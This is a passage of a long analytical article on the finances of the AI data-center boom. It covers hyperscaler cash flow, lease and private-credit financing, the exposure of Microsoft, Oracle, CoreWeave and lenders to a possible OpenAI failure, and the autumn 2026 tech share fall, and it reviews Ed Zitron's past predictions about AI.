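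But spending cannot keep rising as fast as it did at that company, where it grew twentyfold in nine months. Another twentyfold increase would cost more than the engineer. Firms have begun to watch their bills. Millward reported in October that Microsoft's Copilot licenses for small and medium-sized businesses would come with a default limit on usage charges from 1 December, and that resellers could set it to zero. Nadella says customers are asking how to manage their costs and that he does not want them "token-maxxing", or using as many tokens as possible whether or not the results improve. Nine in ten Copilot queries now go through a system that picks a model partly by price.

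Programming alone is too small a market to pay for the data centers. The United States had 1.9 million people in software jobs in 2024. If employers spent $856 a month on each of them, the total would be about $20 billion a year. Ten times as many programmers at the same price would bring in about $195 billion, and the labs would keep part of that. Microsoft, Amazon and Google needed to bring in far more, $270 billion to $315 billion a year, on what they had spent by the summer of 2026. Despite criticizing Zitron, The Argument agrees that coding is probably not a large enough market to justify the planned construction unless AI keeps improving.

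The rest of the demand has to come from other kinds of work, where use is growing from a smaller base. Microsoft's Amy Hood expects office workers to take up usage-based pricing more slowly than programmers have. Stanciuc reported that Nadella told CNN in July that AI must produce growth across the whole economy, or "we're not going to have this movie end well". At $28 a month for each office worker, earning $100 billion a year would take about 300 million paid seats, ten times as many as Microsoft had sold by July.

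## How the building is financed and how a failure would spread

Microsoft could lose OpenAI as a customer and still pay for its data centers from its earnings. Oracle and CoreWeave probably could not, because both have borrowed heavily to build for AI customers. Zitron warns shareholders in Microsoft, Amazon and Google, but a failure would hurt weaker companies and their lenders most.

### From earnings to outside money

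For most of the boom, the largest builders paid for data centers with cash from software, advertising and retail. By the third quarter of 2026, that cash no longer covered the spending at Amazon, Alphabet or Meta, according to figures 鲍 collected. The last column shows how much each company would have had to cut capex that quarter to break even in cash.

| Company | Free cash flow, July–September 2026 | Cut needed to break even |
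|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −$33.5 billion | 43% |
| Alphabet | −$9.1 billion | 18% |
| Meta | −$2.1 billion | 6% |
| Microsoft | +$18.6 billion | None |

Together the four companies spent $26 billion more than they brought in. Some of Alphabet's shortfall was unusual, because it paid a $5.2 billion European Union fine and was building up a stock of its own chips to sell. But the credit rating agency S&P expects negative free cash flow across the six largest builders, including Oracle and SpaceX, in 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until about 2029.

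A company can fill such a gap from savings, by borrowing or by selling shares. Alphabet sold about $85 billion of new shares in June 2026, enough to cover more than two years of outflows at its third-quarter rate. Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025, while its free cash flow was still positive.

Microsoft's annual report shows that it sold no bonds in the year to June and repaid $3.0 billion, although Quirke (2026), in *Oracle Is One Step From Junk*, counts it among the active issuers. Microsoft had $40.3 billion of debt and $76.8 billion of cash and short-term investments.

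Even so, Microsoft's free cash flow makes its position look more comfortable than it is. Its operations brought in $182.9 billion that year and it paid $115.9 billion for property and equipment, which left free cash flow of $67.0 billion. It also acquired $24.6 billion of assets through finance leases, which work much like buying on credit, and its unpaid bills for property and equipment rose by $19.8 billion. If Microsoft had paid cash for all of it, only about $22.6 billion would have remained, less than half of what it gave shareholders in dividends and share buybacks.

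### Leases and project companies

A hyperscaler can also get a data center without buying one. An investment firm sets up a company that owns a single project, and the hyperscaler agrees to rent the finished building. The project company borrows against the promised rent to pay the builders, then repays its lenders as the rent comes in. Many of the lenders are *private credit* funds, which lend companies money from pension funds, insurers and wealthy investors without going through a bank.

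The hyperscaler doesn't record the project company's loan as its own debt. It must record a liability for the rent once the lease begins, but until then the commitment appears only in a note to its accounts. Microsoft's note lists $329.1 billion of leases that have not begun, eight times its debt. These are mostly for data centers, and some depend on conditions the other party must still meet. The leases start between now and 2033 and run for up to 20 years. If they last 15 years on average, they will cost about $22 billion a year.

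Meta's Louisiana campus shows how much of the risk can stay with the tenant. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80% of the project. When Meta announced the arrangement in October 2025, it said its first lease would last only four years, with options to extend. Lenders would be unlikely to finance a project that large on four years of rent, so Meta also guaranteed part of the campus's value for its first 16 years. If Meta leaves early and the campus is worth less than the agreed amount, Meta must pay toward the difference. Leaving would therefore be expensive in a data center glut, which is when Meta would most want to leave.

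The risk of these commitments varies greatly between companies, and it depends more on the tenant's other income than on the size of the commitment. Bawa (2026), in *Microsoft's OpenAI exposure matches Oracle's. Only Oracle got downgraded*, points out that S&P lowered Oracle's rating even though Oracle had committed to less rent than Microsoft or Meta.

### Who could absorb a loss

The table ranks the main groups by how well they could survive OpenAI's failure, from strongest to weakest. The order is a judgment, and companies within a group differ.

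| Group | What it would lose | What it could fall back on |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta | Rent, unpaid bills and the value of stakes in labs | Large profits from other businesses |
| Nvidia and other large chip makers | Future orders | High profits and payment for chips already delivered |
| Data center lenders | Interest and part of their loans | A claim on the buildings and chips |
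| Oracle | Nearly half of its backlog | A profitable software business, with heavy debt |
| CoreWeave and other neoclouds | Rent and access to new loans | Little, since most of their income goes to lenders |

A *neocloud* is a newer company that mainly rents out AI chips. Nvidia ranks high because it keeps the money it has already earned even if a customer fails, but its sales would fall sharply if its customers stopped building. If the four hyperscalers cut their 2026 capex, which should exceed $720 billion, by a fifth, their suppliers would lose about $145 billion in annual sales, including roughly $100 billion for makers of chips and other computing equipment.

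### What Microsoft would lose

OpenAI brought Microsoft $24.1 billion of revenue in the year to June 2026 and owed it $6.0 billion at the end. If OpenAI stopped paying, Microsoft would rent the machines to someone else, so the yearly loss depends on how many it could fill and at what price:

Revenue lost = OpenAI's payments × (1 − share of capacity rented again × new price / old price)

If Microsoft rented out half the capacity at half the old price, it would recover a quarter of the revenue and lose about $18 billion a year. The calculation treats all of OpenAI's payments as rent, although some of the money is a share of OpenAI's sales. The last column uses the pace of July to September, when OpenAI brought in $10 billion, according to Bishop.

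| What Microsoft rents out again | Lost from $24.1 billion a year | Lost from $40 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, at half price | $12 billion | $20 billion |
| Half, at half price | $18 billion | $30 billion |
| Nothing | $24 billion | $40 billion |

In the middle case, idle machines would use no electricity, so Microsoft might save about $3 billion of running costs, based on the older figures. Its yearly profit would then fall by about $15 billion. It would also have to write off the $6.0 billion of unpaid bills, six times the $1.0 billion it has set aside for all customers who may not pay. Its accounts value the group of investments that includes its OpenAI stake at $12.0 billion, so it could write off at most that much on the stake. The first-year total would be at most $33 billion, about a fifth of Microsoft's $165.9 billion pre-tax profit, and more than half of it would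 not recur.

Microsoft's free cash flow would fall from $67.0 billion to about $52 billion, slightly more than the $48.7 billion the company paid out in dividends and buybacks. On the stricter measure that counts leased assets and unpaid bills, only about $7.6 billion would be left, so Microsoft would have to borrow or buy back fewer shares.

Microsoft's shareholders would lose more than its accounts suggest. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, Microsoft's stake of roughly 25% was worth about $213 billion, many times the amount on its books. Microsoft would also be left with leases on buildings meant for growth that never came. Where a lease covers only the building, Microsoft could avoid buying the chips to fill it, which make up most of the cost of a campus.

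### Why Oracle is in more danger

Oracle, a database software company, is building more data centers than its profits can pay for. In July 2026 S&P cut its credit rating to BBB−, the lowest *investment grade*. Anything lower is *junk*, which many funds are not allowed to hold. If Oracle dropped one more notch, those funds would have to sell its bonds, and Oracle would have to offer higher interest to attract other buyers. Bond investors were already pricing the debt closer to junk, according to *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade* (Stanciuc, 2026). Microsoft has the highest possible rating, AAA, while Alphabet has AA+ and Amazon AA.

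One of S&P's two main reasons was that it had underestimated the cost of Oracle's plans. It raised its forecast of Oracle's yearly capital spending from $60 billion to $95 billion. Quirke reported that S&P now expected Oracle to spend about $42 billion more in fiscal 2027 than its operations bring in, nearly double the earlier forecast. The other main reason was OpenAI, which S&P named as a key credit risk because it accounted for about half of Oracle's $638 billion backlog.

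S&P's comparison of Oracle with the hyperscalers supports part of Zitron's case and undercuts another part. 董's *标普下调甲骨文债券评级，点名OpenAI为“信用风险”* reports that S&P thought Amazon, Google and Microsoft could use spare machines for their own services if OpenAI failed, while Oracle would be left with idle data centers. But S&P also thought OpenAI's collapse would badly hurt the three larger companies' balance sheets. Microsoft's accounts suggest that the damage to Microsoft would be large but bearable.

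Rod Dubitsky, a longtime critic of Oracle's credit rating, gives more recent figures in *AI Patient Zero* (2026). He reports that Oracle has $135 billion of debt and another $300 billion of binding leases and equipment purchases. Its backlog has grown to $664 billion, and OpenAI accounts for about 45% of that, or roughly $299 billion.

Under the Microsoft test, losing OpenAI would leave Oracle with barely enough contracted revenue to cover its debt and binding commitments. If Oracle rented half the capacity OpenAI has contracted for to others at half price, it would recover $75 billion and lose $224 billion over the life of the contracts. The rest of its backlog is worth about $365 billion, so its contracted revenue would total $440 billion. Its debt and binding commitments come to $435 billion, before it pays for electricity, staff or tax. The comparison is rough, because Oracle's software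 customers will keep renewing contracts that are not yet in the backlog, and Oracle could probably cancel or resell some equipment.

Oracle is also more exposed than Microsoft because of timing. Microsoft has collected years of payments from OpenAI and built much of the capacity out of profits, while Oracle is paying for construction now and will earn most of OpenAI's rent later. If OpenAI's payments slowed, Oracle would still owe its landlords and suppliers in full.

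Dubitsky thinks Oracle's credit rating should be six notches lower. He estimates its debt, including obligations beyond ordinary borrowing, at 9.3 times its yearly earnings, and considers three times right for an investment-grade company. The price of *credit default swaps*, which work like insurance and pay out if a borrower defaults, partly supports his view. In November, insuring $10 million of Oracle's debt cost about $300,000 a year, up from less than $60,000 twelve months earlier. If lenders expect to recover 40% of their money after a default, that price implies a default risk of about 5% a year. The true risk is probably lower, because sellers of swaps also want to be paid for taking on the risk.

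### CoreWeave's interest bill

CoreWeave has plenty of customers, but its operating income in the third quarter didn't cover its interest. *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026) reports that revenue rose 168% to $3.66 billion that quarter and that the backlog grew from $104 billion to $132.5 billion in three months. Operating income was only $207 million, about a quarter of the $846 million CoreWeave paid in interest, and the company lost $709 million.

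The AI spending can continue only if someone keeps financing it. CoreWeave had about $46.9 billion of debt at the end of September and plans capital spending of $37 billion to $39 billion in 2026, nearly three times its expected revenue. It has ruled out new unsecured bonds for the parent company through 2027 at current interest rates. Such bonds give the lender no claim on particular assets, and CoreWeave's existing ones pay roughly 14% or 15%. It hopes to pay about half that on a new loan secured by its customers' contracts. The lenders will accept less interest because they are relying more on the customers than on CoreWeave for repayment.

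Customers have also begun to finance CoreWeave directly. They advanced it $2.1 billion in the third quarter, more than its operating cash flow, according to Global Data Center Hub's *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026). In November CoreWeave expected about $9 billion more in prepayments and deposits over the following three months. Customers' willingness to pay years ahead is further evidence of a shortage of machines. But they can lose their money if CoreWeave fails, so the advances also spread the risk.

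### What lenders could recover

A lender to a single data center depends on the tenant's rent and, if that stops, on what the site would sell for. Suppose a project company spends $10 billion on a campus, borrowing $8 billion of it at 7.5% interest, and the tenant fails after three years. About $6.8 billion of the spending went to computing equipment that lasts six years, and $3.2 billion went to buildings and power systems that last 20.

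By then the equipment would be worth about $3.4 billion if it had lost value evenly, and the whole campus about $6.1 billion. In a glut the equipment might sell for half that, which would reduce the total to $4.4 billion. The lender's loss also depends on whether the borrower has been repaying principal or only paying interest.

| Loan | Still owed | Loss at ordinary prices | Loss in a glut |
|---|---|---|---|
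| Equal payments over six years | $4.4 billion | None | About none |
| Interest only | $8.0 billion | $1.9 billion | $3.6 billion |

Lenders who insist on early repayment can survive even a bad failure, but those who are repaid at the end depend on old chips keeping their value. There are already signs of strain. Dubitsky cites reports that an $18 billion loan for a New Mexico data center linked to Oracle traded at 90 cents on the dollar, meaning investors wanted a 10% discount to take it over.

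### One failure, step by step

Suppose that in 2028 OpenAI, which needs outside money to pay for its computing plans, tries to raise $100 billion and can't find investors at a price it can accept. It would probably have enough cash to continue for some months. It would cut training first, because its paying customers need inference every day but can wait for the next model. It would then ask Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon to accept smaller or later payments.

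Outsiders might first notice the trouble in Microsoft's quarterly filing. In September 2026, OpenAI's unpaid bills equaled about 66 days of Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI. A jump to 100 or 120 days would suggest that Microsoft was giving OpenAI more time to pay. The suppliers would then reduce their backlogs, and their shares would fall even if OpenAI never went bankrupt.

Machines that OpenAI no longer wanted would come onto the market. Rents would fall, first for customers without long contracts and then for others as their contracts came up for renewal. A neocloud like CoreWeave, which already earns less than its interest bill, would have less income just when it needed new loans. Its collateral would lose value as rents fell, so lenders would lend less or charge more interest. Some neoclouds and project companies would default, and their lenders would take over the chips and sell or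 rent them, pushing rents down further.

The hyperscalers would respond by building less. Amazon could have brought its free cash flow for the twelve months to September back to zero by cutting its capital spending by about 20%. That would protect Amazon, but Nvidia would sell fewer chips, construction companies would lose contracts, and power companies would have fewer buyers for plants they had begun to build. The hyperscalers could not stop at once, because by September Alphabet alone had committed to $924 billion of future purchases.

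Shareholders would take the remaining losses. OpenAI's investors could lose everything. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft would write down their stakes, reversing some of the gains that had lifted their profits, and investors would probably value Anthropic less as well. Other labs would find it harder to raise money. Lenders had trouble valuing OpenAI even in good times, and SoftBank, one of its largest shareholders, reportedly had to reduce a loan backed by OpenAI shares from $10 billion to $6 billion.

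This sequence would probably stop early if the problems were specific to OpenAI. OpenAI's customers, who paid it $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, would still want AI, and many would move to Anthropic or Google. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion that quarter on computing it rented at short notice, half as much as OpenAI paid Microsoft, so it would be an obvious candidate to rent some of the idle machines.

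A failure with a wider cause would be much worse. If businesses everywhere cut their AI budgets, or investors stopped funding all the labs at once, Anthropic would give up machines at the same time as OpenAI. Microsoft might then be unable to rent out even half of the capacity at half price. Zitron assumes this wider kind of failure when he argues that no other demand exists.

### The fall in AI shares

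AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, and the losses reached the largest companies in the last week of October. Alphabet's shares dropped 12.6% in a day, the most since it went public, after its search advertising growth slowed and it spent more cash than it brought in. Lang and Uberti (2026), in *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper*, reported that Intel's shares then fell 29%, also a record, after it predicted a long slowdown in personal computer sales. Earlier scares had mostly involved smaller companies with too much debt, and strong profits at the largest companies had calmed investors each time.

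The worst day was 5 November, two days after the Democrats won the midterm elections. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), published during that day's trading, reported these falls.

| Shares | Fall on 5 November |
|---|---|
| Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), a chip maker | 15% |
| Nebius, a neocloud | 15% |
| CoreWeave | 12% |
| Nvidia | 9% |
| GE Vernova, which makes power equipment | 6% |
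| Amazon | 2.5% |
| Alphabet and Microsoft | 2% |

The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, closed down 5.5% at 24,315, about 12% below its record of 6 October. Companies in the narrower Nasdaq 100 had lost more than $2 trillion of market value during the day. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) overstates the fall if the measure is the Nasdaq Composite, which lost nearly 6% on 3 April 2025, after President Trump announced new tariffs.

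Share prices had not recovered a month later. The Nasdaq fell again on 4 December, to 24,187, according to Xinhua. The website 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026) that the main index of chip makers had lost a quarter of its value over October and November.

Reporters gave several causes for the fall. Investors feared that the Democrats' victory would slow the construction of data centers, and Oreskovic linked it to votes against such projects. UBS analysts estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30% of the capacity the United States expected to add in 2028. Interest rates had risen in late summer, which made borrowing harder for neoclouds. Reuters also cited worries about the return on AI spending, the cause closest to Zitron's argument. The price of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record.

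A fall in share prices can't by itself confirm Zitron's warning that the labs will be unable to pay and that nobody else will want the machines. Investors can sell for other reasons, and some of their reasons in November suggested the opposite. For example, if local opposition stops new data centers, existing ones become scarcer and their owners can charge more. Investors also put $81.3 billion into Anthropic's record share sale that month.

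Shares in neoclouds and chip makers fell several times as much as those in Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft, so investors seem to agree that the hyperscalers are much safer. Falling prices can also cause trouble, because CoreWeave and Oracle need new money every year, and that money costs more when their shares and bonds fall. Microsoft was already tightening its oversight of some projects by Nebius and two other data center builders, Reuters reported, since a supplier that can't raise money may not finish a building that Microsoft has agreed to rent.

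### Effects on the wider economy

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centers had so far raised US economic output by about 0.3%. The stock market boom brings the total to about 0.6%. Construction has added so little, despite being one of the largest peacetime investment booms in American history, because most of the money pays for imports, especially chips. If construction stopped, much of the lost production would be in Taiwan and South Korea.

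An end to the boom would therefore be unlikely to cause a deep US recession through construction alone. In an economy of about $32 trillion, 0.3% is a little under $100 billion a year, whereas US output fell by about 4% in the recession of 2007 to 2009.

Falling share prices could do similar damage by making households feel poorer. Economists often assume that people spend about three cents less a year for each dollar of wealth they lose. At that rate, a $2 trillion fall would reduce annual spending by about $60 billion, or 0.2% of US output, if Americans owned all the shares. In January 2026 the International Monetary Fund estimated that a moderate fall in AI share prices, combined with tighter credit, would take about 0.4 percentage points off that year's global economic growth.

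The effect on credit is the hardest to estimate, because private credit funds publish little about their loans and one fund may lend to several data centers that depend on the same lab. The Bank of England warned in December 2025 that AI companies' growing use of debt would increase the risk to financial stability if share prices fell, since lenders would lose money too. Most investors who lost money on technology companies after 2000 had bought shares with their own money, and the recession was mild. In 2008, the losses on mortgages fell on banks that had borrowed nearly all the money they lent. The AI boom began much closer to the technology boom of 2000, but it becomes more like the mortgage boom as builders finance more data centers with loans.

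## How Zitron's earlier claims have held up

AI shares fell sharply in autumn 2026, almost two years after the first deadline Zitron set for a collapse. In March 2024, he wrote in *Have We Reached Peak AI?* that AI had "three quarters to prove itself before the apocalypse comes", which gave it until the end of that year. Since then he has been right about OpenAI's need for money and Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI, but mostly wrong about what the models could do, what they would cost to run and how soon the boom would end.

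| Date | Claim | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | AI has three quarters before a collapse | Wrong |
| July 2024 | Models cannot do much more and are not getting much more efficient | Wrong |
| July 2024 | OpenAI must raise more money than any startup ever has | Borne out |
| July 2024 | OpenAI is very unlikely to raise several record rounds | Wrong |
| November 2024 | Meta is dying, and Google and Microsoft no longer know how to grow | Wrong |
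| July 2025 | OpenAI provides about 77% of Microsoft's AI revenue | Broadly borne out |
| July 2025 | AI agents will never work | Wrong |
| August 2025 | The two labs will find it almost impossible to go public | Wrong for Anthropic, open for OpenAI |
| August 2025 | The boom could be over by about February 2027 | Open, but very unlikely |
| November 2025 | OpenAI spends two or three times its revenue on inference alone | Wrong |

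The table covers only claims specific enough to check, so it cannot show how often he is right overall.

### What he saw early

In July 2024, Zitron argued in *How Does OpenAI Survive?* that OpenAI would have to break fundraising records repeatedly, and he expected another huge round soon. That autumn OpenAI raised $6.6 billion, the largest venture capital round up to then, as Zitron pointed out in *OpenAI Is A Bad Business*.

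The July essay also described circular financing two years before the Bloomberg interview. Zitron cited a report that much of Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI came as credits for Azure. He compared this to an airline investing in a company by giving it air miles. Microsoft could count the credits as revenue when OpenAI used them.

A year later, Zitron wrote in *The Hater's Guide To The AI Bubble* that $10 billion of Microsoft's $13 billion in AI revenue came from OpenAI. The Information had reported the $10 billion figure, and Zitron inferred that Microsoft's other AI revenue was only about $3 billion, in a year when it planned to spend $80 billion on capital expenditures. Bloomberg later estimated OpenAI's share at about 70%, based on Microsoft's 2026 annual report, which supported his claim.

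However, he was wrong about the trend. After Microsoft stopped updating the $13 billion figure, he guessed that AI revenue was "either flat or not growing". Microsoft reported a $37 billion run rate for January to March 2026, up 123% from a year before. The earlier rate was therefore about $16.6 billion, so the business had already outgrown $13 billion when he wrote. This is a reason not to assume that the missing update of July 2026 means bad news.

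He has also changed his mind about how OpenAI's failure would affect Microsoft. In 2024 he thought Microsoft might benefit whether OpenAI survived or failed, because it had the rights to OpenAI's technology and had risked little cash. By 2026 he thought a failure would badly damage Microsoft. The change is reasonable, since Microsoft had by then spent more than $100 billion on the relationship, most of it on infrastructure.

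### OpenAI's survival

Zitron said in 2024 that, to last more than two years, OpenAI would have to manage its dependence on Microsoft, raise record sums repeatedly, make its models vastly cheaper to run and find new uses that could automate whole jobs. He thought most of this had no precedent, but he did not say OpenAI would certainly collapse.

Most of this happened. OpenAI renegotiated its deal with Microsoft and raised the money. According to The Argument, matching GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, now costs about a thousandth of what it did at release. Programming agents are a major new use of AI, although they have not replaced programmers outright.

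Zitron guessed that OpenAI would need $20 billion over two years to keep going. It lost more than that on its operations in 2025 alone. He underestimated the losses, but he underestimated even more how much money investors would provide. A single funding round in March 2026 raised $122 billion. He also thought OpenAI needed more than $10 billion a year in revenue and would have to replace "entire chunks of the labor force" to get it. OpenAI passed that mark in 2025, and by the third quarter of 2026 it was taking in as much in three months.

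Zitron's own reporting disproved his claim about inference costs. *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case* (Lovely, 2026) quotes him as saying in November 2025 that inference alone cost OpenAI two or three times its revenue. The claim matters because growth brings a company closer to bankruptcy if each new customer adds to its losses, whereas enough growth can eventually cover the cost of training if each customer adds to gross profit.

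The accounts that Zitron obtained in June 2026 show the following.

| OpenAI | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.7 billion | $13.07 billion |
| Cost of revenue | $2.65 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Gross margin | 28% | 43% |

These margins may leave out some of the cost of serving free users. But even Zitron's own figure for OpenAI's spending on inference on Azure in the third quarter of 2025 was about equal to the company's revenue, well short of two or three times as much.

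### His conditions for a collapse

In August 2025, Zitron's *AI Bubble 2027* set out what would have to happen for the bubble to burst. These conditions were more useful than a bare prediction because other people could check them. Four of them stood as follows in December 2026.

| Condition | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Investors stop funding AI companies | Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November |
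| OpenAI or Anthropic collapses | Both are growing quickly, though OpenAI loses heavily |
| A large technology company ends its spending spree | The four hyperscalers' 2026 plans rose during the year |
| CoreWeave fails | It is still operating, but its operating income does not cover its interest |

Zitron based his date of about February 2027 on an estimate by Jon Sakoda, a venture capitalist, that investors would run out of money in six quarters if they kept spending at the same pace. Anthropic alone now has enough money for several years, so a general collapse by that February would require a very sudden change. The condition involving CoreWeave is the closest to being met.

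Zitron has not given up the forecast. The Miami Herald's *Ed Zitron predicts an OpenAI collapse* reported it again in 2026.

### The growth of the big technology companies

In a talk in November 2024, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that Google and Microsoft were pushing AI because they no longer knew how to grow. *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, by Dan Luu, a programmer who has also scored the predictions of well-known futurists, compares these claims with the companies' financial accounts. The table shows how much revenue grew in each period.

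| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 16% | 22% | 22% | 30% |
| Alphabet | 9% | 14% | 15% | 23% |
| Microsoft | 12% | 15% | 17% | 18% |

Zitron responded in 2026 that the growth comes from the two labs. That cannot explain Meta's growth, since Meta rents out little or no computing, and it explains only part of Microsoft's. Assuming OpenAI's payments rose as fast as the rest of Microsoft's AI business, Microsoft's revenue without them still grew about 14% in the year to June 2026.

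### What the models can do

Zitron was most wrong about the technology itself. In July 2024, he wrote in *Pop Culture* that generative AI "cannot do much more than it is currently doing". He was sure that OpenAI had no secret breakthrough coming. Later that month, he discussed Strawberry, OpenAI's project to make models reason, and said it might require "entirely new branches of psychology and mathematics". OpenAI released the resulting model, o1, in September.

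One of Zitron's two main reasons for expecting progress to stop was that the labs would run out of text to train on. The labs have since trained models on tasks that a computer can check, such as writing a program that passes its tests, so the models can learn from these tasks without new human writing.

The second was hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact, which he said nobody could fix. Models still make them. NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) that 14% of the answers seven chatbots gave about voting logistics in October were wrong or outdated. But models have improved since 2024 despite hallucinations, which Zitron did not expect. Luu points out that a model can run the code it has written, see the errors and try again until the tests pass. It can therefore produce working code even though its first attempt is often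 wrong.

By July 2025 Zitron was writing that AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, did not work and never would. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents had completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Anthropic reported in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) that dozens of agents directed by one researcher had taken 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

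Zitron (2026) concedes in *The AI Hater's Manifesto* that the models can be useful for "speeding up small units of work". He describes using one to install an add-on for the game Minecraft, which "sort of worked" but broke other things. Asked to imagine what the technology could do in a year, he answers, "the same thing, I guess?" That prediction is unlikely to hold, given that OpenAI's success rate doubled in seven months.

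His narrower warning, that people should not hand over their work entirely to AI, has better support. OpenAI's agents succeeded only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves its models to users. Demirer and colleagues found that AI tools raised programmers' coding activity much more than their finished releases. An agent that fails half its tasks can still save a lot of time if someone can tell which tasks it failed.

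### Which of the five claims need the models to be weak

Three of the five claims in Zitron's case against the spending do not depend on how good the models are. These are that the data centers cost a certain amount, that OpenAI and Anthropic are the largest customers, and that the hyperscalers have invested in both companies.

Zitron's claim that the labs cannot pay their bills depends partly on how good their models are. A better model helps a lab charge more and win customers, but it also costs more to train, and competitors may soon match it. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell capable models, yet only Anthropic has earned enough to cover its computing bill. Investors can still be ruined when the technology they fund is useful. The Argument makes the same point about the dot-com boom, when the internet became as important as investors had hoped but many of the companies they backed failed.

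Zitron's claim that no other demand would replace the AI labs' depends more than his other claims on how useful AI is. If AI does useful work, users whose supplier fails or raises prices will look for another supplier rather than stop using it. Zitron's poor record on the models is therefore a good reason to doubt this claim, but a much weaker reason to doubt his figures for who buys computing today.

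His estimate of the industry's size has the same weakness. He told Vanity Fair that large language models, without the "insane financialization", were probably a $30 billion-a-year industry, according to *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?*, a post on the technology blog Pixel Envy. Anthropic's revenue alone was running at $68 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, and the company made a profit on the adjusted measure. Zitron's figure could be right only if investors' money paid for more than half of Anthropic's sales and the rest of the industry sold almost nothing.

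### The Argument's critique

The Argument compares what Zitron wrote in 2024 and 2025 with what he wrote in early 2026. In the earlier articles, he argued that companies were hardly using AI, that they told investors it added little to their revenue, and that the models were expensive to run. This was plausible in 2024, but by April 2026 use had spread and costs had fallen. The Argument says Zitron had turned to accusations of fraud because his economic case had become harder to make.

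Zitron said he would bet that OpenAI counted free use of its models as revenue, though he admitted he had no proof. OpenAI had just announced revenue of $2 billion a month. Investor documents that later became public show revenue of $6.7 billion for April to June, up 18% from the previous quarter. That puts January to March at about $5.7 billion, or $1.9 billion a month, close to what OpenAI had announced.

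He was also suspicious of reports that Anthropic was earning $2.3 billion to $2.5 billion a month by April, but Anthropic's prospectus shows an average of $3.9 billion a month for April to June. One of his earlier suspicions came partly from arithmetic errors. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom Luu quotes, found that Zitron's spreadsheet of Anthropic's 2025 revenue counted ten days in March twice and treated two months as one. Zitron's total was $3.6 billion, but the prospectus shows nearly $4.6 billion.

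The Argument says that a case for a bubble "simply must turn on revenue projections", and gives an example from the research group Epoch AI, which estimated what OpenAI earned from GPT-5 over the model's whole life. Epoch concluded that OpenAI made money serving the model, but not enough to recover its development cost before a newer model replaced it. That is a serious worry about OpenAI, and it does not require anyone to have lied. Zitron could not make this argument while he insisted that the labs lost money on every customer.

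Zitron's August essay partly meets the demand. He bases it on forecasts by Barclays, UBS and Wells Fargo that run as far as 2028. He treats the cloud companies' revenue as real and asks where it comes from, which makes the essay much stronger than his accusations about invented sales. Most of his figures on customer concentration hold up reasonably well.

But these are forecasts of what the labs will spend on computing. Whether they can afford it depends on what their own customers will pay, which Zitron does not forecast. He writes that the labs would have to grow at an "impossible rate" but does not calculate that rate or compare it with their recent growth. He also accepts the analysts' view that most of the revenue will come from two customers, but doubts their expectation that those customers will pay.

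In the essay, Zitron says that to change his mind he would need to see several other companies spending as much as the AI labs, large AI revenues from Microsoft's and Google's office software, and forecasts for 2028 with many customers each spending billions. All of this can be checked. But he leaves out the most obvious way he could be wrong, which is that OpenAI and Anthropic keep growing and pay their bills. The data centers could then earn back their cost without any other customer of that size.

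### The interests of critics and defenders

Zitron now makes his living from his warnings. He wrote in August 2026 that his paid newsletter and podcast had become his business and that he had nearly 115,000 subscribers. A sudden change of mind would lose him readers. Luu quotes the security researcher Michał Zalewski, who thinks that audiences reward firm, provocative positions until a writer can no longer give them up.

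Longreads (2025), introducing a profile of Zitron in *Wired*, noted that he was still a publicist for mostly technology clients, some of them in AI. Those clients gave him a reason to be kinder to the industry. By the following August he said he no longer really did that job. He has also said that he owns no shares and has no short positions (bets that a share price will fall). Some investors complain that he therefore has no "skin in the game", but a short seller would have had a stronger motive to exaggerate.

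Zitron's critics also have financial interests, though smaller ones than those of the companies he attacks. Lovely was selling a book about the AI industry. Luu owns AI shares through index funds and has invested in some startups. Luu also chose which predictions to score from a list that ChatGPT drew up, and expects the review to contain errors. The figures for Meta's revenue and OpenAI's gross margin come from the companies' accounts, so none of this affects them.

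### What an early warning is worth

A warning about a bubble can be years early and still be right. In December 1996, Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, asked whether "irrational exuberance" had pushed up share prices. The Nasdaq Composite, then at about 1,300, passed 5,000 in March 2000 and fell to about 1,100 in October 2002. An investor who sold on Greenspan's warning missed large gains but could later have bought the same shares back for less.

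Zitron's first deadline has not passed that test. The Nasdaq closed at about 16,100 on the day he published it and at 24,187 on 4 December 2026, about 50% higher even after the autumn's losses.

Zitron's confidence is a separate problem. According to Luu, he called Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot so unrealistic that the company's chief executive should be fired, but Gemini reached 750 million by the deadline. One way to measure overconfidence is the *Brier score*, the average of (p − x)², where p is the probability a forecaster gives to an event and x is 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better.

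Suppose a forecaster makes ten predictions and seven come true.

| Probability given to each prediction | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.29 |
| 70% | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 |

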